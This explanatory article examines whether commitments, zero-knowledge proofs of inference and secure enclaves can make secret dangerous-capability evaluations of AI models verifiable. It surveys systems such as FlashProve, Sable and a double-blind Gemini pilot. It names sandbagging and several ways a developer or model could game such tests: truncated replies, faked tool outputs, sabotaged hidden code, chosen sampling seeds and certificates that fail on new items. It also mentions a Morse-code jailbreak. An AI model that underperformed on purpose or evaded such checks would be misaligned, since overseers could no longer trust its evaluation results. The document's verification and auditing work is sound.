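# Whether cryptographic verification makes secret AI evaluations trustworthy

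## Secret evaluations and what an outsider must take on trust

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, lists the usual subjects: knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the capacity to act autonomously. Most of these tests consist of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator gives the model each item, grades its answers and reports the share it solved. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 with four sets of hard biology questions and three groups of longer tasks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release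 Testing Report*. In one group of tasks, the model had to design genetic sequences that get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order.

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure a model's potential for misuse. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary forward along a path to misuse. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user wants and which filters are applied to its output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) documents that developers nevertheless rely on the results when they tell governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release.

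### Why evaluators keep their tests secret

A secret evaluation is one whose questions, transcripts (records of what the model wrote) or detailed results are not public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers the two separate reasons for this secrecy.

Test items may be hazardous. A test of weapons knowledge may need question-and-answer pairs that explain how to make a weapon, and a full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would show others how to break them. Harmless questions can also draw dangerous answers from a model. With OpenAI's content filters switched off, SecureBio saw GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally produce such answers, including analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

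Disclosed test items can also end up in training data, because AI developers collect text from the public web. A model may then be tested on questions it has already seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this contamination in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Test makers sometimes plant a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and filter it out, but ISED considers it difficult in general to keep anything public out of training data. Even if only some items are published, a developer can generate practice questions that resemble them, so ISED expects a substantial reduction in risk only where evaluators hold back a large proportion.

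Leaked questions and answers raise a model's score on an ordinary benchmark, which makes the model look more capable than it is. They also raise the score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but there a high score counts against release, so the developer does not want it. A developer who knows the questions, however, could train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. Evaluators therefore have reason to hide the questions from the developer as well as the public.

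How much an outsider learns about a secret evaluation depends on who the outsider is. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. The public would get the research question, the general method, the limitations and the main findings. Trusted networks of experts and government agencies would also get the detailed methods and the full threat models. Private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses would be shared only with the few parties who need them for a decision. A member of the public will therefore usually see a description of a secret test and its overall result.

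### Who holds what

The developer normally holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Outside evaluators often can only send prompts and read replies, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test secret.

Whoever wrote the test items holds them, whether that is the developer's own staff, a contractor, a government institute or a nonprofit. An outside author who tests through the developer's interface has to send the developer the items in plain text and rely on contracts and promises not to log them. Under its published rules, SecureBio keeps a reserve set of tasks that it shares with no one and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the rest. For its other private tests, it withholds solutions and scoring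 information from developers and reports only overall statistics, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

Both sides can have the transcripts, since the evaluator collects the replies and the developer's own machines produce them, but the developer has more control over what is published. It decides what goes into its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Evaluators told the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that no standards govern what such reports include or leave out. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. SecureBio lets a developer mark confidential business information for removal before publication, but does not let it hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

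An outsider with only the published documents cannot check much. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers and asked whether a reader could validate each one from what the maker had released alongside it. He scored only 21% as directly verifiable. Most of the failures came from vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the procedure and missing access to the test setting. The sample is small, and Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept.

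### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model solved 66 of 200 secret items, or 33%, in a test of dangerous skills. The developer's own rule forbids release at 35% or above, so it declares the model safe to release. Four more solved items would have blocked the release.

Real announcements have a similar structure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies a threshold from the company's own safety framework to its Astra model, using public and private benchmarks and expert judgement. That threshold is described in words, for example that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The invented ceiling is simpler, which makes it easier to see what else the announcement depends on. The invented announcement is also a claim that a model falls short of a capability. The Frontier Model Forum reports that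 some experts want more openness for such claims than for others, because readers have to be able to review the evidence that the capability is absent.

Seven things must hold before 66 out of 200 supports the words "safe to release".

1. The tested model is the released one. Developers produce many versions of a model in the weeks before a launch. SecureBio describes the GPT-5.6 Sol version behind its results as one "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so a reader depends on that statement being true.
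2. The developer or evaluator fixed the items beforehand. Otherwise someone could look at the answers and exchange items that the model solved for items that it did not.
3. The run and the scoring took place as stated. A dishonest developer need not cheat with any subtlety here, because it can make up the outputs or the total.
4. The developer left out no runs. Scores vary from run to run and from version to version. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best. Under a ceiling the temptation is to publish the lowest.
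5. The items measure the danger. Evaluators call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is said to measure. Two hundred textbook questions might say little about whether a model can guide an amateur through an attack.
6. The evaluators tested the model at full strength. This depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that bring out what a model can do, and on the harness, the software around the model in a test, with its prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. SecureBio's DNA-screening task gives an idea of the stakes: the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals found a way past a commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, while the launch version refused the task outright. A low score may also come from sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model or by arrangement of its developer.
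7. The conclusion follows from the score. Someone chose 35%, and someone decided that a result just below it means safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, finds that developers' reports frequently fail to convey the limits of the tests and the uncertainty these bring. *The Singapore Consensus* goes further and holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after release.

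A good enough record could in principle establish which model was tested, whether the items were fixed, how the test was run and whether the record is complete, because these are facts about files and events. Deciding whether the items capture the danger, whether the testers tried hard enough and whether 33% is low enough takes expert judgement, though evidence also bears on these questions. Without any further means of checking, an outsider has to accept all seven on institutional trust, which means relying on the competence, independence and honesty of the bodies that design, run and report a test.

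### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret file, such as the weights or the test items, without revealing it. The developer feeds the file and a random number into a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. The developer publishes the string before the test and keeps the file and the random number. An auditor who later receives both can repeat the calculation, and even a one-word change to the file will produce a different string. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, relies on the same property to detect any change a provider makes to evidence after committing to it. A commitment shows only that the file stayed the same. The file may contain a poor test, and a developer may have committed to several tests and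 later mention only one.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The prover performs a calculation on secret data and produces a file that anyone can check by a public procedure. If the statement is false, the prover has only a negligible chance of producing a file that passes. In the invented case, the statement would be that there are weights matching one commitment and 200 items matching another, and that the stated procedure, applied to both, gives 66 correct answers. This provides computational integrity, the guarantee that a computation was run as stated on the stated inputs. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked quickly. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents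 proofs of inference for small models with secret weights and public test inputs.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key that the manufacturer certifies. When the enclave starts, it issues an attestation, a signed report of which software it is running. The owner of the model weights and the owner of the test items each check that this report matches the software they agreed on before sending in their files. This allows a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the items. Trask and colleagues have tried one on a Google Gemini model. An enclave lacks the mathematical basis of a zero-knowledge proof. Its protection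 fails if the chip's secrets leak, if the agreed software has a security flaw, or if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company work together against the users.

### What advocates and critics expect of them

Advocates of cryptographic verification start from how little an outsider can check today. South and colleagues point out that customers and auditors must take a closed model's results at face value, and that a provider may have an incentive to advertise one model and serve another. A proof would make both an invented score and a substituted model detectable. The idea predates the present tools. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should make claims for which others can examine the evidence, partly because this would reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race with competitors. Verification has a further benefit for secret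 tests, where the parties often distrust each other. An evaluator fears that the developer will train on its items, a developer fears for its weights, and each can later dispute which version the other supplied. Enclaves and commitments address those worries without either party having to prove its good character. Advocates need not hold that a proof makes a test good, and South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical. Advocates argue that a developer who wanted to mislead could no longer simply report a false score, and would have to do it through the items, the prompts or the ceiling, where experts can at least object.

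Critics reply that these are the places where a misleading result is most likely to come from. A developer could commit to its weights and its 200 items, run the test once, correctly, and publish a valid proof of a score of 66, yet still have chosen weak items and lazy prompts. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that technical verification schemes rest on unexamined assumptions, which their designers need in order to turn a messy governance problem into a computation. Dishonest developers can exploit the gaps, and the public then trusts results it shouldn't. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives this some experimental support. The researchers engineered a model's training data so that a cryptographic scheme could certify more than 99% accuracy on the audit set, while the model scored below 30% on fresh samples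 of the same kind. They think better protocols can repair the flaw, and they propose one, which is a milder conclusion than that of Paris and colleagues. But such a repair covers only new items of the same type. It doesn't help if that type of item was the wrong thing to measure, and a reader who sees a valid certificate beside the 33% may not consider that possibility.

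## Proving that a stated model produced a stated score

In the invented announcement, a developer reports that its model solved 66 of 200 secret items. Before the developer can prove this, it has to turn the report into a mathematical statement that is either true or false. Let $W$ be the model's weights and $D$ the test, a list of $N$ items $x_1$ to $x_N$, each with its reference answer. The model with weights $W$ gives the reply $f_W(x)$ to item $x$. The scoring rule $g$ is a program that compares a reply with the reference answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score $s$ is the average of these marks:

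$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(x_i, f_W(x_i)\big)$$

In the example $N$ is 200, 66 of the marks are 1, and $s$ is 0.33. The developer then works through five steps.

1. It publishes a commitment to $W$, and whoever wrote the items publishes a commitment to $D$.
2. It runs the model on all 200 items and keeps a record of the calculation.
3. It applies the scoring rule to each reply and adds up the marks.
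4. It gives the weights, the items, the random numbers behind both commitments and the record to a proving program, which produces the proof.
5. It publishes the score, both commitments, the inference and scoring programs without their secret data, and the proof.

### What the reader learns about the 66

A reader who runs the public checking program on the published material, and finds that it accepts the proof, knows the following:

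> The developer holds a file of weights that matches the first commitment and a list of 200 items that matches the second. When the published inference program runs those weights on those items and the published scoring program marks the replies, 66 pass.

The word "holds" is based on a property called knowledge soundness, which means nobody with realistic computing power can produce an acceptable proof without having the secret files.

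The statement covers a calculation and its result, but not when the developer ran the model or how many other models and tests they tried first. It also applies only to these 200 items, which is why Luck and colleagues could build certified models that fail on new items.

If the statement leaves a detail open, such as the length of replies, the developer can choose it to its own advantage. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, reports that a rival system, Anthropic's FlashProve, accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. With a score ceiling of 35%, a developer could stop the model just before it answers, so that it fails the item, and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs therefore cover the rule for when a reply ends. The statement should also specify the prompt template, the maximum length and the number of attempts.

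A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret files from its reader, but whoever makes the proof must have them. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore make this proof only if it receives the test items in plain text. Having the developer commit to its weights before it receives the items partly protects the test, because any later training would change the weights so that they no longer match the commitment. But the developer has still seen the test and can train its next model on it. South and colleagues don't face this problem, because their test inputs are public. Multi-party computation lets two parties calculate on data that neither shows the other, but it can be expensive. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimates roughly that training even a small eight-layer image model this way, with protection against cheating,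 could take 5 petabytes of traffic and $450,000 in network fees. A secure enclave costs less but requires trusting the hardware.

### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems check equations between whole numbers, so the developer has to rewrite every operation of the model as equations. One such operation is finding the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. A language model does this repeatedly because it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and, in the simplest setting, always picks the token with the highest score. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues express the claim that $c$ is the larger number as two conditions. $(c-a)(c-b)$ must equal 0, so that $c$ is one of the two numbers, and neither $c-a$ nor $c-b$ may be negative. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 7, only 7 meets both conditions. The value 5 fails because 5 − 7 is negative, and 9 fails because (9 − 5)(9 − 7) is 8. For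 functions that don't reduce to simple equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in the full record of a 32-billion-parameter model's calculation on a single text of 16,384 tokens. The prover commits to this record and combines all the equations it must satisfy into a few algebraic expressions, so the checker doesn't have to go through the numbers. The prover must then evaluate the expressions at points it can't choose, because a hash of its own earlier messages determines them. A record with a false entry will almost certainly give a wrong value at those points. Solberg calculates an error probability of $2^{-103}$ for each round of Sable's protocol, under standard idealised assumptions.

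Using whole numbers creates two difficulties. The first is that the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12, so a false equation can look true. The designer has to prove that the numbers stay below the limit at every step. The second, which matters more for evaluations, is that the proof is about a whole-number copy of the model rather than the original. Developers make this copy because ordinary models calculate with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds, and the rounding can depend on the order of additions and on which other requests the machine is processing.

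### Small models in 2024

South and colleagues built the first end-to-end system for proving test scores of this kind. It converts a model from a standard file format into equations, produces one key for proving and one for checking, and makes a proof for each test input. They tried it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, older statistical models such as linear regression and random forests, part of a face generator, and small language models, including a copy of the GPT-2 design that they ran on a sample of programming problems. The complete package for a digit test, with a proof for every image, is under 100 MB.

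Proving a language model's output takes more computation, because the system needs a separate proof for every token generated. But the developer can make those proofs in parallel, since it has the whole reply before it starts proving.

South and colleagues offer different ways of packaging the results. The one that takes the least computation is to publish all the proofs with the model's outputs and let readers calculate the score. Readers can then look for things the developer wasn't testing, such as a face recogniser that does worse on some groups of people. This doesn't work for a test of weapons knowledge, because the outputs themselves may be dangerous, so the developer needs a further proof that reveals only the score. South and colleagues warn that this further proof takes more computation, that someone has to audit the scoring code, and that tests with a different answer format need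 new code.

Their design also connects the tested model to the one customers use. Every proof includes a hash of the weights, so a customer who doubts a reply can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produced it. The provider sends the reply at once, keeps a small record and makes the proof later, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". Each challenge covers only one reply, but random challenges can detect repeated substitution. If a provider secretly used another model for 10% of its replies, the chance that 30 random challenges would all miss it is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the check would also protect a developer against insiders who tamper with a model in use.

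Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended proofs to training. In their system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The developer can then compute any function of the data and weights and prove that the result is correct. That function could be a test score, or a check for whether any of the 200 items occurs in the training data, which would directly address the worry about contaminated tests. The system protects the weights but reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't detect deliberately poisoned data. Auditing cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. For the image model, however, proving a single training step on one picture took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and large language models train on trillions of tokens.

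### FlashProve and a 400-billion-parameter model

The main obstacle to proving the outputs of large language models was the time and computation required. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual overhead of a full proof at a thousand times the original computation or more. They cite an earlier system, zkLLM, which took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters.

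Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to show that a reply came from the model a provider claims to run. It also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the uses in the technical report include letting independent evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public.

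The team tested FlashProve on a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's openly available model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of those parameters on any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

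Proving took about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ordinary use here means the time a standard engine takes to read a prompt, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Engines read tokens much faster than they write them, so the factor would be lower for a long reply.

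A mistake in the protocol or the checking program could let a false claim through, so the team wrote the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs show that the checker accepts honest proofs, that it rejects false claims except with negligible probability, and that the cryptographic proofs reveal nothing about the weights. They also cover a slow checking program written in Lean, but not the fast one written in C++, although the two programs agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to compare them by hand. The prover has not been formally verified either. A fault in it can't make a sound checker accept a false score, but it could leak the weights.

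According to Infobae, FlashProve's technical report lists many limits that matter for evaluations. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and doesn't cover random sampling. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

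FlashProve also proves a reply, not a score. Checking a proof requires the prompt and the reply as well as the commitment to the weights. The public has neither the secret items nor the replies, so it couldn't check any of the 200 proofs. The evaluator could check them, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator's count of 66. To remove the need for that trust, the developer would have to prove that 200 valid proofs exist for the committed items and that 66 of the replies pass under the scoring rule. Cryptographers use the term recursion for a proof about checking other proofs. Solberg has built part of what this would require for Sable. Checking one Sable proof of a 4,096-token text involves about 4.2 million steps of a hash function, and proving the equations for each step takes 2.8 microseconds, or about 12 seconds per proof. That doesn't include other work that Solberg hasn't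 yet measured.

### The whole-number copy

The whole-number copy does not exactly reproduce the model that people use. Ticong reports that when Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the copy's choices, none matched at every token. Solberg notes that on ordinary text FlashProve's copy picks a different top token from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. If replies diverged at the lower rate, and independently at each position, fewer than one in a thousand would match for 100 tokens in a row, which makes Anthropic's result less surprising.

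An evaluator can get round this by testing the copy directly. The proof then holds, but it covers only the copy's score, and the developer still has to argue that the original would have done no better. Solberg measured this gap for Sable on two Qwen3 models, whose whole-number versions scored up to 1.6 points lower on a general knowledge test and up to 1.7 points lower on school mathematics. A loss of 1.7 points on the invented test would be about three items, and four items separate 66 from the ceiling. The gap on a hazardous-capability test could be larger or smaller, but an error that lowers the score favors a developer that wants a low one.

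Solberg proposes serving customers the whole-number version, so that the tested model and the served model are the same. That version generated text as fast as a common compressed version when handling one request at a time, and 79% as fast with 32 at once. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the served model as it is. The provider records the ordinary floating-point calculation, and the proof checks randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding errors. The guarantee is therefore a matter of degree, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, a few changed tokens could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Tightening the limit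 from a half to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and the proving work rises roughly in proportion. Song is an independent researcher whose figures are self-reported, and the full prototype proof runs on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

### Speed and strength

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that proves every token of a reply for two smaller language models. Its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, much less time than FlashProve's. Proving is slower, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, though the team reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

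Anchuri and colleagues replaced the full proof with random checks. Their prover commits to the activations, the intermediate values that the network calculates. The checker picks a random output value and recalculates it from the committed weights and the values in the layer below. It then picks one of those lower values, recalculates it the same way, and repeats this down to the input. The team chose this over the simpler method of checking single values at random positions because they found that the activations of two different models tend to diverge only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the prover had run a different model.

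The method from Anchuri and colleagues cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but it shows the checker some of the model's weights and activations and gives a narrower guarantee. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, it always caught a substitute model that behaved very differently, and it withstood the natural forgery attempts the team tried. The formal framework covers only substitutes whose behaviour differs substantially. A developer that wanted a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities would more likely use nearly the same model, with a little extra training to make it fail on one subject, and the framework does not guarantee that the method would catch this. The team recommends the method for settings with many repeated queries or with penalties for providers caught cheating, so it would suit checks on a model in daily use better than a single test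 on which a release depends.

### The cost of proving 4 million tokens

If the evaluator gives the model 10 attempts at each of the 200 items and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens, the total is 4 million tokens. At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, a single H100 would need about 10 hours.

The 2,000 tokens have to include the prompt. FlashProve's rate counts every token in the 1,024-token window because the proof retraces one pass of the model over the whole text. If the 2,000 tokens were the reply alone and each prompt added 500, the time would rise to more than 12 hours. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the one token that follows the window. A developer who made a separate full-window proof for each of the 4 million tokens would need more than a year. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed. Solberg points out, however,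 that this setting doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. That leaves a developer some room to pick among acceptable tokens.

The table compares the time each system takes for 4 million tokens. The comparison is only rough, because it assumes that time grows in proportion to length and the systems ran on different hardware. VerInf is an earlier system whose speed Infobae takes from Anthropic's report.

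| System | Model | Reported speed | Time for 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 110 tokens a second | 10 hours |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 65 tokens a second | 17 hours |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 16 days |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 6.5 years |

The 10 hours of proving would cost about $25. Solberg puts a 92.5-second Sable proof at 6.4 cents, which implies about $2.50 an hour for the graphics processor. An H100 may cost more, but proving would still be a small part of a serious evaluation's budget.

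FlashProve can't run this test because 2,000-token attempts don't fit into its window. The developer can't split an attempt and prove the halves separately, since every token depends on all the tokens before it. With attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, proving would take about 5 hours. The 2,000 proofs would fill some 38 GB, and checking them one after another on 24 threads would take more than 9 hours, longer than making them. Using more computers would shorten the checking, but few members of the public will do that.

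Multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, where the model's whole answer is one letter, fit best. Proving 200 such items, each with a prompt that fills the context window, would take about half an hour, even with the default setting that confirms a single token.

Sable handles longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens, but it isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, and a test with 2,000 attempts would require about a tenth of that number. The developer of a closed model therefore can't release Sable proofs to the public.

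### Tools, long transcripts, random sampling and AI graders

Many tests of dangerous capabilities ask a model to carry out a task with tools, for example to break into a practice computer system by running commands and reading the results. A proof of inference covers what the model wrote, given what it read, but not whether the results it read came from the practice system. Song explicitly leaves the truth of tool outputs out of scope. A developer could thus feed the model false error messages until it gave up, then produce a valid proof of the failed attempt. To close this gap, the developer would also have to prove the practice system's computation, or someone independent would have to operate the system and sign its outputs.

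Such tasks also produce long transcripts. Attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to every token before it, grows with the square of the transcript's length. At 16,384 tokens, it makes up about half of Sable's work. The proof takes 398 seconds, and the prover uses 72 of the graphics processor's 96 GiB of memory. If the same pattern held for a transcript eight times as long, one proof would take about 4 hours, and 2,000 proofs would take about 11 months on one processor. The length also includes the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer.

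With random sampling, the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes. Most services work this way, and evaluators rely on it when they give a model several attempts. Without sampling, a whole-number model gives the same reply to the same prompt each time, so the 10 attempts in the example would be identical. Sable can prove sampled replies by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies and proving that the model used them. The developer must not choose that value, because it could try thousands and prove the run with the lowest score. In a secret evaluation, the evaluator would have to supply it after the developer has committed to its weights.

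Written answers need a grader, which is increasingly another AI model. The scoring rule $g$ then contains a second neural network, and the developer must also commit to the grader's weights and prove its computation. If the grader reads each 2,000-token attempt with 500 tokens of marking instructions and writes 200 tokens of its own, grading adds 5.4 million tokens to the test's original 4 million. If the grader is another company's closed model, that company has to make the proof. If a human expert marks the answers, there is no computation to prove, and the expert can at most sign the marks.

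## Running a test inside secure hardware

A developer that proves its own score has to see the test items. A secure enclave can keep the items hidden from the developer, because the developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files to a machine that neither can look into. The enclave also runs ordinary programs, so a model inside it can use floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long transcripts, all of which are difficult to handle in proofs of inference. Trask and colleagues, citing an Nvidia blog post, put the slowdown at less than 5%, whereas FlashProve takes about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally. However, users of an enclave have to trust the hardware and all the software inside it.

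### From the chip's keys to a signed report

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who don't fully trust their cloud company. The company could read the data on its machines, or run a different program from the one the customer ordered and send back false results.

Encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading an enclave's data. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory or took the disk should find only scrambled data.

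The attestation is the defence against a substituted program. The chip signs it with a key derived from secrets burned into the hardware. It contains a hash, called a measurement, of each layer of software in the enclave: the firmware, the core of the operating system, the programs that start everything else, and finally the application. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, so a change to any layer produces a different hash.

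A hash shows that the enclave runs a particular version of a program, but an outsider can't tell from the hash what the program does. This is why Trask and colleagues want reproducible builds. If the source code is public and building it always produces the same file, bit for bit, anyone can build the program and compare hashes. One honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

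Before sending anything secret, each party then checks for itself that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the measurements match those it expects. It also sends a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and each party uses this key to set up the encrypted connection for its files. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show a valid attestation from one machine and collect the files on another.

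The software must also be secure, because the chip will sign the hash of any program, even one that leaks data. If the enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code. The enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its programs can send out little or nothing.

The lowest layer is the processor's microcode and security firmware. These are closed-source, so nobody outside can rebuild them, and users must trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out two limits on how this trust could be abused. The firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to single out one victim, and the attestation depends on the firmware version, so a user can reject an outdated one.

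### Code that one party hides from the other

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation has two customers who also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the two-customer case with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation and then send their balances.

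This works because both millionaires can read the program. In an evaluation, the developer's inference code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal its methods. If either side runs code that the other can't read, that code could copy the other's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues solve this with an allow-list. A language model's inference code consists largely of calls to elementary functions in public software libraries, such as a function that adds two arrays of numbers, and these functions don't send data anywhere. The developer shows the evaluator most of its code and blacks out the sensitive lines. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out lines use only functions on the agreed list. The evaluator can do the same with its own code.

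An allow-list prevents leaks, but it doesn't rule out sabotage in the hidden code. A developer who wanted a low score could use only permitted arithmetic to make the answers worse whenever a prompt mentions a certain subject. The evaluator would still see a clean report from the tool and a valid attestation. One remedy would be to require the service that customers use to run the same code, with the same hash, so that the sabotage would also make the product worse.

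### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a company's closed model on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to an exam in which the student hasn't seen the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as outside evaluators.

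AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered topics including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompt writers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. Singapore's institute used its own private set, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

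The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software through which the parties submitted, approved and ran their code. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and evaluation code.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. The only special power this gives it is to switch the machine off.
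3. Both parties ask for the attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its files, with the same format and invented contents, for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and its code, with any lines it wants to hide blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's visible code and the tool's report on the hidden lines, then approves or refuses.
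7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it, or to both.

The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100, both of which support enclaves. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, so the results apply to the original model.

The sixth step did not go entirely to plan because Google's inference code relies on proprietary functions that don't appear in open libraries, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering. Part of the code therefore could not be inspected and was not limited by the allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. For that part, AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave software and on trust in Google to keep its prompts secret.

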